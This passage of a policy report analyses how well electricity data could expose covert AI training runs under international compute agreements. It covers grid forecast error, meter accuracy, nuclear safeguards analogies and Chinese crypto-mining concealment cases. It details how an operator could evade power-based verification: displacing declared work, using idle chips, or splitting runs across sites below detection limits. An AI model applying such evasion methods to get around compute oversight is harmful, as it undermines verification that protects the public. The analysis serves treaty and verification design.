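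PJM's forecasters do somewhat better, although they work later in the day and with real weather forecasts. *System Operations Report* (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026) gives an average hourly error of 1.60% for July 2026. Earlier in the year, the error ranged from 1.34% in May (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) to 1.76% in February (Smith and Kimmel's March report). If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 1.6% means a standard deviation of about 2%. On 89 GW that is 1.8 GW, so the limit is still about 50 runs.

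On seven days in July, PJM's forecast for the peak hour was wrong by more than 3%. On a summer peak of 150 GW, a 3% error is 4.5 GW, the load of 35 secret training runs. Smoker and Kimmel attribute two of these errors to cool weather with smoke in the air, and the others to heat, thunderstorms or rain that the forecast had missed. RTO Insider's *load forecast error* reports that PJM also overestimated demand during the winter storm of late January 2026.

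Weather changes over the months of a training run, so averaging seems likely to help a lot. If hourly errors were independent, averaging the 2,400 hours of a 100-day run would reduce PJM's σ from 2,650 MW to 54 MW. The detection limit would then be 195 MW, not far above the load in the running example.

But the errors are far from independent. A forecast that is too low at noon is usually still too low at one o'clock. Nikseresht found that the error in PJM's total for a day was about 3.9 times what independent hourly errors would produce, so averaging over 24 hours reduces σ by only about a fifth. The daily errors also persist from one day to the next. At the persistence Nikseresht estimated for PJM, averaging over 100 days would reduce σ by a factor of four, instead of the factor of ten expected from independent errors. This rough extrapolation puts the limit for the whole run at 1.9 GW,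 or the load of about 15 such runs.

Even this assumes a forecast that isn't updated with recent demand. Good forecasts are, so after a couple of weeks they would include the secret training load and the discrepancy would fade. To avoid this, the verifier would have to predict demand from weather, the calendar and older data. When Nikseresht removed the part of the forecasting model that learns from recent errors, the model's average error for PJM rose from 2.13% to 3.50%.

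Another approach is to watch for a shift in demand to a new level. Nikseresht calculated how long a detector would take to notice such a shift if its false alarms averaged at least five years apart. Nikseresht measured the shift relative to the ordinary daily surprise, the part of each day's demand that earlier days could not have predicted. For a shift as large as one ordinary surprise, detection would take 16 days if errors were independent, 67 days at about PJM's estimated persistence, and 350 days if persistence were somewhat stronger. A shift twice as large would take 8 days to detect at PJM's persistence. By the same formula, a shift half as large would take close to two years, long after a 100-day run had ended.

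The real shifts that the detector found in PJM were very large. One was a 3.89 GW fall in demand, 30 times the size of the running example. The detector dated it to 9 March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and raised the alarm four weeks later. In New England, it raised 11 alarms in nine years, and eight of them matched documented events, mostly storms that cut off power or kept people at home.

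### From a zone to a single meter

Forecasts for smaller areas can reveal smaller loads. Nikseresht also forecast demand separately in New England's eight zones, where typical errors ranged from 27 MW in Rhode Island to 106 MW in Connecticut. A new 130 MW load would stand out within a single hour in Rhode Island, where the detection limit is 97 MW. It would also exceed the limits in Vermont (101 MW) and New Hampshire (126 MW), but fall just short in Maine (137 MW). In Connecticut, where the limit is 382 MW, it could pass for ordinary forecast error.

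Substations are the next level below the zone. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) breaks down one utility's forecast error by bus, a node of the transmission grid where power flows to a local area. Errors at different buses can cancel. Around noon on one summer Friday, the error for the whole utility fell while the errors at its buses grew. Errors at other buses can likewise mask a hidden load in the utility's total, so the verifier does better to check each bus separately. Suppose a substation normally carries 60 MW and the verifier can predict that to within 10%. The relative error is worse than for any region, but σ is only 6 MW and the limit is 22 MW. The running example would triple the substation's load.

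At the site itself, the utility has a revenue meter, which is the meter it uses for billing. The American standard for accurate revenue meters, ANSI C12.20, and the international IEC 62053-22 sort them into classes such as 0.2 and 0.5. The number is the largest error in percent that the standard allows over the meter's main operating range, under reference conditions. A large site's current and voltage are too high for the meter to handle directly, so transformers scale them down first, and each transformer adds an error of its own, commonly up to 0.3%. Combining a class 0.2 meter with 0.3% for current and 0.3% for voltage gives

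√(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.47%

At a data center drawing 400 MW, that is 1.9 MW, and the detection limit is 6.8 MW, about the draw of 5,300 H100s. The calculation treats the largest permitted errors as typical, so the limit would be lower with good equipment. However, much of the error is bias, which will not average out over the year. Someone also has to check that the equipment still meets its accuracy class. RTO Insider reports that in April 2026 a PJM committee endorsed dropping the requirement to send PJM actual meter test results.

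The verifier can achieve a limit of 6.8 MW only if it knows how much power the data center should be drawing. If the declared work depends on customer demand, and the verifier can predict the load only to within 5%, σ is 20 MW and the limit rises to 72 MW. The added load in the running example is more than 1.5 times that limit, so it would still be visible, but an operator could add secret chips drawing 50 MW and have a good chance of going undetected. At this level of uncertainty, a more accurate meter would help little until the verifier can predict the load better.

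| Where the verifier looks | σ | Detection limit (3.6σ) | Limit as a multiple of 130 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| National data-center total of 200 TWh, known to 5% | 1,140 MW | 4,100 MW | 32 |
| U.S. data centers in 2026 (302 TWh), known to 5% | 1,720 MW | 6,200 MW | 48 |
| U.S. grid losses, known to 0.1% of supply | 470 MW | 1,700 MW | 13 |
| PJM, one hour | 2,650 MW | 9,600 MW | 74 |
| New England, one hour | 338 MW | 1,200 MW | 9 |
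| Connecticut, one hour | 106 MW | 380 MW | 2.9 |
| Rhode Island, one hour | 27 MW | 97 MW | 0.7 |
| 60 MW substation, predicted to 10% | 6 MW | 22 MW | 0.2 |
| 400 MW data center, load predicted to 5% | 20 MW | 72 MW | 0.6 |
| 400 MW data center, meter error only | 1.9 MW | 6.8 MW | 0.05 |

The annual rows are based on a hidden load that runs all year. If it ran for only 100 days, the multiples in those rows would be 3.65 times larger. The percentages for the national totals, the losses, the substation and the data center's predicted load are assumptions, while the regional and zonal errors are measured.

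Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy monitoring might catch only large violations. The top half of the table supports this, with detection limits in the gigawatts. The limit falls to the size of a real training run only when the verifier has data for a small area, which requires the local utility's cooperation.

### The same problem in a plutonium plant

Nuclear inspectors have used this formula for decades. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium, which a state could use in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares the plutonium entering the plant with the plutonium leaving it and in stock. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the smallest loss that this bookkeeping could be expected to detect:

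E = 3.29 × δ × A

δ is the relative measurement error, and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories. The 3.29 is the sum of two z values of 1.645, one for a 5% false-alarm rate and one for a 95% chance of detection.

The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990 that, with a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year, E would be 246 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's detection goal is a "significant quantity" of 8 kg, so more than 30 significant quantities could go missing without clear evidence in the accounts. The small German plant at Karlsruhe produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year, so the same 1% error would have made E about 10 kg, close to the goal. Because measurement error grows with throughput while the amount needed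 for a weapon is fixed, equally careful inspectors could miss many more bombs' worth of plutonium at the larger plant.

Data centers have the same problem with scale, and it is worse in two ways. Plutonium does not appear or disappear in significant amounts inside a plant, so if none has been diverted, the plant's accounts should balance to within measurement error. No such rule determines how much electricity customers should use. The electricity needed for a given amount of computation also keeps falling, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

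Inspectors have also long dealt with bias. In January 2003, Japan admitted that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received since it opened in 1977, a gap of nearly 3% of everything it had processed. Japan later attributed most of the gap to plutonium in waste and to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any. Twenty-five years of records had not averaged the error out because the same mistakes were repeated each time.

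The Thorp plant in Britain provided an accidental test when a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities, into a sealed part of the building. According to Lyman, the accounts showed the first sign of trouble about eight months after the leak began. The accountants still noticed the problem before the plant's safety instruments detected it.

The IAEA responded to these limits at Rokkasho by adding other kinds of evidence. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, say that everyone involved always recognized that measurement alone could not statistically detect the loss of one significant quantity. Inspectors therefore set out to confirm that the plant was operating as its owner had declared. They have more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, which together track the fuel from the storage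 pond to the final product. An on-site laboratory analyzes their samples, and they verify the material in process about every ten days. They can also visit parts of the plant at short notice and inspect operating records. During construction, they checked the pipework and helped calibrate nearly 100 tanks.

All this was expensive, and some of it worked poorly. Reviewing camera footage took too much of the inspectors' time, and adding tamper protection to equipment already designed or installed raised its cost considerably. Ehinger and Johnson still rate well-trained inspectors inside the plant above any instrument. The nearest equivalent for a data center would be evidence of what the chips are doing.

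### Where power monitoring stops working

The verifier expects no load at a secret new site, so if a utility finds a customer drawing 10 MW on a previously empty plot, there is no statistical doubt that the full 10 MW is new. The utility still has to work out what the customer is using the power for, and smaller sites have more innocent explanations to rule out.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a utility can see a load of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, but cannot tell from its size that it is AI. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, that also draw flat, continuous loads. They say a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 MW, resembles a hotel or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration, and between 1,325 and 30,000 declared data centers worldwide are at least that big. A site with 100 H100-equivalents, or 100 kW, has no power signature that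 distinguishes it from millions of other commercial customers.

Power monitoring therefore starts to fail at about 10 MW and is of no use by itself at 100 kW. Satellite detection has a similar limit. One automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Because the two methods rely on different clues, a building that looks ordinary from above might still be detectable from its electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that all methods combined can still detect most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. They do not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, partly because an operator can generate its own power at any of these sizes.

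Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on the largest training run the agreement allows, which Koopmanschap and Barten list for each proposal. Two of the proposals, *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP. On chips as efficient as those that trained Grok 4, such a run would draw about 260 MW for 100 days, which is above the detection limit in six of New England's eight zones. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a ceiling a thousand times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could reach it in 100 days with about 200 H100s drawing 260 kW, a load that probably only the building's own meter would register.

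## What does the grid see when secret training replaces declared work?

When an operator diverts chips to secret training, the site no longer needs the power that their previous work used. A meter on the grid connection records only the difference:

ΔP = N × (p_training − p_displaced) × overhead

Here N is the number of chips diverted. The two p terms are the average power of one chip, including its share of the server's power, during the covert training and during the work it replaces. The overhead is the site's power usage effectiveness.

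Suppose 1,000 chips draw 0.9 kW each on declared work and 1 kW each on training, at a site whose total power use is 1.2 times what the chips draw. If covert training replaces the declared work on all of them, it uses 1.2 MW, but the site's total rises by only 0.12 MW.

### Power for training, inference and idling

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) measured the power drawn by a server with eight H100s. The server drew 1.86 kW when idle, or 233 W per chip. Training a language model with 13 billion parameters raised this to 7.92 kW, or 990 W per chip. Training an image classifier took 4.68 kW when the server processed 512 images at a time and 6.26 kW when it processed 4,096. The server never drew more than 8.5 kW, even in a stress test, although the manufacturer rates it at 10.2 kW.

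Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, compared training with inference on four-H100 servers. They added up readings from the processors' sensors, which leave out fans and other parts, so their figures per chip are lower than those of Latif and colleagues. An idle server drew 420 W, or 105 W per chip. Under a steady stream of requests, it leveled off near 2.8 kW, or about 700 W per chip.

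They then used the recorded power profiles to simulate a year of operation at whole data centers. With every server busy, a site doing training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) peaked at 73% of its rated power, or 643 W per chip, while a site doing inference peaked at 80%, or 704 W per chip. On these figures, replacing busy inference with training would slightly reduce the site's electricity use.

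A large covert run would probably draw more power than the training jobs in that simulation. One fine-tuned a language model in very small batches, and the other repeatedly paused training an image generator to test its output. An earlier study of cloud data centers, which Vercellino and colleagues summarize, found that training clusters peaked within 3% of the power available to them, while inference clusters peaked 21% below it. Their average power use may be closer together.

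A chip busy with inference also draws close to its maximum power. *WattGPU* (2026) tested 42 language models on batches of waiting requests and found that a chip's rated power predicted its average draw with a typical error of 4.4%. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of ceiling in both fine-tuning and inference. Once a chip reaches it, more work lengthens the job but adds little to the power draw. A review, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), describes the power needs of training and inference as comparable.

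Kimpson and colleagues assume a much wider gap, with inference averaging about half of peak power and training about 90%. They chose the inference level themselves because they had no measurements from a large site. That level is too low for servers running at full load, but reasonable for servers that are idle for part of the day.

### A tenth of a 1 GW campus

On Epoch AI's assumptions, an H100 with its share of networking and cooling draws about 1.7 kW at its peak, so a 1 GW campus could hold about 600,000 H100s. Newer chips need a similar amount of power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 chips, or 1.8 kW per chip. Suppose the operator diverts a tenth of the 600,000 H100s to covert training, and the overhead is 1.2.

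| What the 60,000 chips did before | Power per chip before | Power per chip in training | Change at the site's meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Latif and colleagues) | 233 W | 990 W | +55 MW |
| Nothing (Vercellino and colleagues) | 105 W | 643 W | +39 MW |
| Image-classifier training in large batches (Latif and colleagues) | 783 W | 990 W | +15 MW |
| Inference, with 60% of servers busy on average (Vercellino and colleagues) | 467 W | 643 W | +13 MW |
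| Inference, with every server busy (Vercellino and colleagues) | 704 W | 643 W | −4 MW |
| Declared training of a similar model | 990 W | 990 W | 0 |

If the campus normally draws 750 MW, the billing-meter error from the earlier example gives a detection limit of about 13 MW, if the verifier knows exactly how much the campus should be drawing. If the verifier can predict the load only to within 5%, the limit is 135 MW. A run on idle chips adds 55 MW, and the verifier would need to predict the load to within about 2% to detect it. A run that displaces busy inference changes the load by less than either limit.

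Predicting a data center's load to within 2% would be difficult. In the simulated inference sites, the standard deviation of power over the year was 28% of the average when 60% of servers were busy, and 20% when 80% were. Much of this variation followed daily and weekly cycles that a verifier could learn, but changes in customer demand would remain. Knowing which chips are in use would help only partly. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) found that, in a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changes in the number of chips assigned to jobs explained only 31% of the variation in power from one five-minute period to the next.

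The 55 MW estimate may be too high. Some experts told Smith and colleagues that idle servers might draw half their rated power, in which case starting a covert run on the idle chips would add only 25 MW. The overhead multiplier also scales cooling and power losses in proportion to the computing load. If those losses stayed fixed instead, the original estimate would fall from 55 MW to 45 MW.

These calculations also require a record from before the diversion began. A new campus that starts covert training while it is still filling with servers has no such record, and its total power is rising anyway.

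### Using chips that would have been idle

A covert run on idle chips adds load, so it is the kind most likely to appear in electricity data. The operator loses no customers, as long as the chips would otherwise have been idle. How large such a run could be depends on how much spare capacity data centers have, and the evidence on this is poor.

The best measurements come from *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), which covers 756 accelerators at a university over 31 days. The accelerators used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at full rated power. Even in jobs lasting two hours or more, they were actively computing only 61% of the time. For another 15%, they had a program loaded but were doing almost nothing, often because they were waiting for data. A university cluster runs many small experiments, so a commercial campus may keep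 its accelerators busier.

Utilization figures for commercial sites are mostly assumptions. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) assumes inference chips are typically in use 20% to 40% of the time. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses 50% for hardware in general, based on information Meta published in 2022. Training clusters are busier, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* puts their utilization at close to 80%.

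If 60% of the servers on the 600,000-chip campus were busy on average, 240,000 chips would be idle, four times the 60,000 that the covert run needs. But they would not all be idle at the same time of day, and in the simulation with 60% average use, every inference server was busy at least a tenth of the time. A covert run that kept all its chips throughout would therefore displace some customers during the busiest hours.

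Many sites also have spare electrical capacity. The average grid connection is probably about half used, so the operator may not need to ask the utility for more. The racks that Latif and colleagues studied could supply 70 kW to five servers, which would draw about 40 kW while training a language model. A verifier watching for new connection requests could miss a 55 MW increase that stays within the site's existing limit.

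The largest AI companies may have less spare power. Ardestani and colleagues say power is now a tighter constraint than chip supply, which gives a company good reason to use all the power it has.

### Displacing customers or research

When a covert training run takes chips that customers are using, the operator can keep the campus's total load flat only by making some customers wait longer or go without. If it moves their requests to idle chips elsewhere on the campus, the total load rises about as much as if the covert run had used those idle chips.

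Secret training doesn't have to displace an equal amount of declared work, because a busy chip can often take more requests without drawing much more power. Wang and colleagues found that energy per unit of generated text fell by a factor of 17 to 72 as the number of requests handled at once rose from 1 to 256. Customers get slower answers, but the operator may be able to keep most of them with little change in metered power.

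The simulation by Vercellino and colleagues indicates roughly how much service would suffer. It refused requests when serving them would have meant waits of more than about ten seconds. It refused none with 40% of servers busy, about 3% at 60%, and about 15% at 80%. The 60% case had about 55% more requests per server than the 40% case, so a site starting at 40% could lose more than a third of its servers before it had to refuse 3% of requests. At a site starting at 60%, losing a tenth of the servers would raise refusals from 3% to perhaps 5%.

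At a site whose chips were always busy, diverting a tenth of them would cut service by about a tenth. Hardware prices in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) give a rough idea of the cost. An H100 with its share of server and cluster equipment costs about $50,000, so 60,000 cost about $3 billion. Spread over a five-year working life, that comes to about $170 million for 100 days, before electricity, staff or profit.

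Customers would notice refused requests and slow answers, but a surge in demand, an equipment failure or the release of a popular model can have the same effects. The financial loss would also be hard to find in the accounts of a company with many campuses, and a government paying for the covert run could reimburse it. A verifier would have a better chance of detecting the covert run if it could compare the requests served with the chip-hours available. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "compute accounting". The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, the verifier checks it, and together they establish whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough for a violation. The verifier would need access to much more than an electricity bill.

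If the covert run displaces declared training, customers lose nothing, and the only harm is a delay to the declared project. The chips do the same kind of work as before, so the formula gives zero at any scale. Epoch AI estimates that training and experiments use about two thirds of AI power, which suggests there would often be declared work to displace. Researchers waiting for chips might complain, but an outsider would have trouble telling their delay from an ordinary change of priorities.

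### Splitting a run between sites

An operator can split a run across several sites. If k sites share it equally, the change at each is ΔP/k, while the ordinary variation at each site stays the same. Suppose 100,000 idle H100s begin covert training, which adds about 91 MW. At a single 400 MW data center whose load the verifier can predict to within 5%, the detection limit is 72 MW, so the increase would be detectable. Split equally across ten such data centers, the increase would be about 9 MW at each, well below the limit.

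Adding the ten readings together recovers only part of what the verifier has lost. The combined increase is still 91 MW, but the limit for the total is 72 × √10, or about 230 MW, if the prediction errors are independent. The limit would be higher still if the errors moved together, for example because customers everywhere started using AI more.

Splitting a training run across sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange large amounts of data after every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before exchanging a compressed summary of the changes. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centers. Putting 5,000 idle H100s to work would add about 4.5 MW at each site, which is below even the 6.8 MW detection limit set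 by meter error at a 400 MW data center.

Rahman modeled a developer who spreads training across many undeclared sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so the developer keeps each site at or below that size and links the sites over ordinary internet connections. Each site would draw about 20 kW, far less than the 100 kW at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider power monitoring useless by itself. Rahman estimates that the developer could pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, and that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take about $31 million and 10²⁶ FLOP about $3.8 billion.

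Splitting a training run across sites makes the load at each site harder to find but increases total electricity use. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a distributed run in the model is 37% as efficient as one on a single cluster, so it would need about 2.7 times as much computation, and roughly 2.7 times as much electricity, to get the same result.

The estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP is the most reliable because it needs the least extrapolation. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the treaty's limit. The estimates for larger runs extrapolate from small experiments to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. They also assume the developer has enough good training data and can keep the operation secret for up to two years. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP.

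So distributed training does undermine rules that depend on finding large clusters, though Rahman argues that other measures can restore much of the protection:

| Countermeasure | Effect on companies and other non-state groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
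| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration based on memory as well as computing power | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The memory rule would require any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s to be registered. Rahman estimates that it would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and force the developer to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The extra sites would need more staff, any of whom could become a whistleblower.

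These measures target hidden hardware, and some would do little about diversion at declared facilities. A chip registry would show the diverted chips at their registered location, and the memory rule would not apply because the operator has already registered the cluster. Whistleblowers and inspectors could still expose the secret training run.

Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* that a cloud provider could probably detect a customer who splits up work to avoid regulation. Detection depends on the provider's cooperation, so it offers no protection if the provider itself is running the covert training.

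### The smallest diversion a verifier could find

The smallest diversion a verifier could reliably find equals the detection limit divided by the change per chip. For the 1 GW campus drawing 750 MW, this minimum depends on what the chips were doing before and how well the verifier can predict the load.

| Work displaced | Load known exactly, meter error only (limit 13 MW) | Load predicted to 2% (limit 54 MW) | Load predicted to 5% (limit 135 MW) |
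|---|---|---|---|
| None, chips idle | 14,000 chips | 59,000 chips | 150,000 chips |
| Inference, 60% of servers busy on average | 60,000 chips | 260,000 chips | More than the whole campus |
| Inference, every server busy | 170,000 chips | More than the whole campus | More than the whole campus |
| Similar declared training | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The table assumes that the run stays at one site, that the verifier has a reliable record from before the run began, and that the displaced requests do not move to other chips at the site. The idle-chip row uses measurements by Latif and colleagues, and both inference rows use measurements by Vercellino and colleagues. If large training runs draw much more power than the jobs in that simulation, a verifier could detect smaller diversions from inference, but the result would not change where secret training replaces similar declared training.

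Regional data is far too coarse to show any of this. The detection limit for a single hour in New England is 1,200 MW, so an operator would have to put about 1.3 million idle H100s to work before the change became detectable, more than twice as many as the campus holds.

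## Has electricity data exposed hidden computing before?

No one is publicly known to have found a secret AI training run through electricity records. The closest real test is illegal cryptocurrency mining, which is also a steady computing load. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that race to solve mathematical puzzles and win new coins. They have good reason to hide if mining is banned or they steal their electricity.

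Researchers studying Bitcoin mining have one big advantage over a treaty verifier because they can calculate the network's total computing power, called the hashrate, from Bitcoin's public records. They measure it in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle. They therefore know roughly how much mining is happening worldwide and only have to work out where.

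### Mining in China after the ban

China had more cryptocurrency mining than any other country until its government banned it in June 2021. The consultancy Rystad estimated that mining took about 1.1% of China's electricity demand in 2020 (Fortune, 2021). China used about 7,500 TWh that year, so miners drew an average of roughly 9.4 GW.

The best-known estimates of what happened next come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). They rely on location data from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share out the rewards. Each miner has to connect to a pool over the internet to get paid. According to this data, China's share of world mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3% in September. In January 2022 it was 21.1%, second only to the United States.

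The Cambridge researchers doubt their own figure of zero, because miners could hardly have found or built enough hidden sites within a month. Many had probably kept mining and disguised their location by connecting through other countries. The same data put 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

More recent estimates give China a smaller share of a much larger network. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) puts China's share at 14.1%, or about 145 EH/s, in the fourth quarter of 2025. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) quotes the analytics firm CryptoQuant's estimate of 15% to 20%. The table below converts these shares into power by multiplying each by the whole network's power. Cambridge put the network's use at 121 TWh a year in 2021, and at about 190 TWh a year in December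 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*.

| Date | Estimate by | China's share | Whole network | Implied power in China | Multiple of 130 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 21.1% | 13.8 GW | 2.9 GW | 22 |
| Late 2025 | Hashrate Index | 14.1% | 21.7 GW | 3.1 GW | 24 |
| Late 2025 | CryptoQuant | 15–20% | 21.7 GW | 3.3–4.3 GW | 25–33 |

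These figures are rough. Neumueller (2023) found that Cambridge had at times overestimated the network's electricity use, so the 2022 figure may be too high. The late-2025 figures may be too low, because the calculation assumes Chinese miners use machines of average efficiency. If their machines matched the network's June 2024 average of 28.2 joules per trillion guesses (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*), 145 EH/s would take 4.1 GW. The total may also have changed since late 2025. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) describes a downturn that is pushing the least profitable machines offline while investors move money from mining into AI.

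None of these estimates of China's share used electricity records. According to *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Hashrate Index uses data from mining pools, sales of mining machines and the software installed on them. An outsider with only national electricity figures would have had little chance of detecting the mining. A load of 3.1 GW uses 27 TWh a year, which is about 0.26% of China's electricity consumption in 2025 and less than three weeks of growth in that consumption.

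At least some people in China must have noticed the 3 GW of banned computing, since somebody was selling the miners electricity. One miner in Xinjiang, in China's far west, told Reuters that the region has more power than it can send elsewhere and that new mining projects were under construction. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) says the authorities seem to have tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as the operators kept quiet. The scale of the mining therefore shows that the ban was poorly enforced, but it is weaker evidence about whether meters can expose hidden computing.

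Even a large change in computing can be hard to measure from outside. After inspections began in Xinjiang in December 2025, industry sources said that miners there had switched off about 100 EH/s, which Harper (2025) converted to roughly 1.3 GW. TheEnergyMag then compared the hashrates of individual mining pools. The steepest falls were at two pools that mostly serve North America, where miners had cut their power use because of a cold snap. Within days, the pools' combined hashrate was only about 20 EH/s below its earlier level. That is 260 to 410 MW of power, depending on the machines, so the first reports may have been several times too high. However, some miners may have switched off during the inspections and restarted afterwards, which the later readings would not show. TheEnergyMag suspects that the inspections began because miners had been boasting about their operations on Chinese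 social media.

### How Chinese officials searched

After China banned cryptocurrency mining, its economic planning agency told local officials to look for abnormal electricity use. But the searches described in Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021) began with internet traffic. Miners have to contact a mining pool, so investigators could trace the machines' internet addresses and use those to find the electricity accounts. The electricity records helped identify the customer once investigators had a lead.

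In Jiangsu province, authorities found about 4,500 addresses linked to cryptocurrency mining, roughly a fifth of which belonged to public institutions. In neighboring Zhejiang, authorities suspected that 184 addresses were being used to mine with public resources. Officials in both provinces were looking at state-owned companies, government agencies, universities and research institutes, all of which have legitimate reasons to run computers and pay large electricity bills.

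The miners in Jiangsu used 260,000 kWh a day, an average of 10.8 MW, or about 0.01% of the province's demand. If that figure covers all 4,500 addresses, each one averaged 2.4 kW, about as much as an electric kettle. A utility would probably notice a single new building drawing 10.8 MW, but this load was spread over thousands of addresses, many of them inside large institutions, and was far too small to show up in the provincial total.

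### The "supercomputing" center in Fuzhou

The case most like a covert run in a declared data center comes from Fuzhou, a city in the inland province of Jiangxi. Xiao Yi became its Communist Party chief in 2015 and promoted a local company as a leader in "big data" and "cloud computing". The company was actually mining cryptocurrency. From 2018, the national government told local governments to help miners leave the business and banned new mining projects under any guise.

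Most of what is known about the concealment comes from a documentary that China's anti-corruption agency made with the state broadcaster, CCTV. *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary* (Yang, 2023) summarizes it. The company ran about 160,000 machines and used about 10% of Fuzhou's electricity from 2017 to 2020. Xiao told government departments to invent statistics and to record the company's electricity use under a different category. *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession* (Shen, 2023) reports that Xiao also told the company to "put up a performance" when other officials inspected it.

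If each machine drew about 1 kW, the company's load was around 160 MW, somewhat more than the running example. That was a tenth of a city's electricity, too much to go unnoticed, so the local utility must have known that it had a very large customer. Xiao's department heads only had to change how the power was recorded, not hide it. Official Chinese figures for data-center electricity depend on how utilities classify their customers, so this kind of falsification could also mislead anyone who used the national statistics.

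The court's account is narrower than the documentary's. In August 2023, a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (Shen, 2023) reports the court's finding that Xiao had given mining firms financial and "electricity-related" support between 2017 and 2021. *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (Caixin, 2023) also reports the sentence and bribes of more than 125 million yuan. The claims about invented statistics and staged inspections come from the documentary, which aired before the verdict and featured a confession by a man in custody. These details therefore call for some caution, although they are consistent with the court's finding on electricity.

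A lawsuit also provides some independent support for the size of the operation. The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021) reports that Genesis Mining, a foreign customer that had placed its equipment in the Fuzhou data center, sued for the return of 560,000 graphics processors and 60,580 Bitcoin machines. If the graphics processors were installed six to a machine, a common arrangement in mining, the total is about 154,000 machines, close to the 160,000 in the documentary.

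The lawsuit also seems to have exposed the company. In 2018, it stopped paying Genesis its mining income and later began keeping the coins for itself. Genesis sued in 2019, met resistance from the local government and took its complaint to the German embassy. The case eventually reached China's supreme court, and the attention from senior officials revealed that the "supercomputing" center was mining cryptocurrency. By then the company had received seven or eight groups of visitors on some days. An accurate meter reading would not have helped those visitors detect the mining, since nobody was hiding the size of the site.

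Other mining may be happening in Chinese data centers today. A source at a mining-machine maker told Reuters that some local governments had built too many data centers, and that the resulting surplus of electricity and computing power had helped mining recover. The source did not identify any sites.

### Stolen electricity in Malaysia

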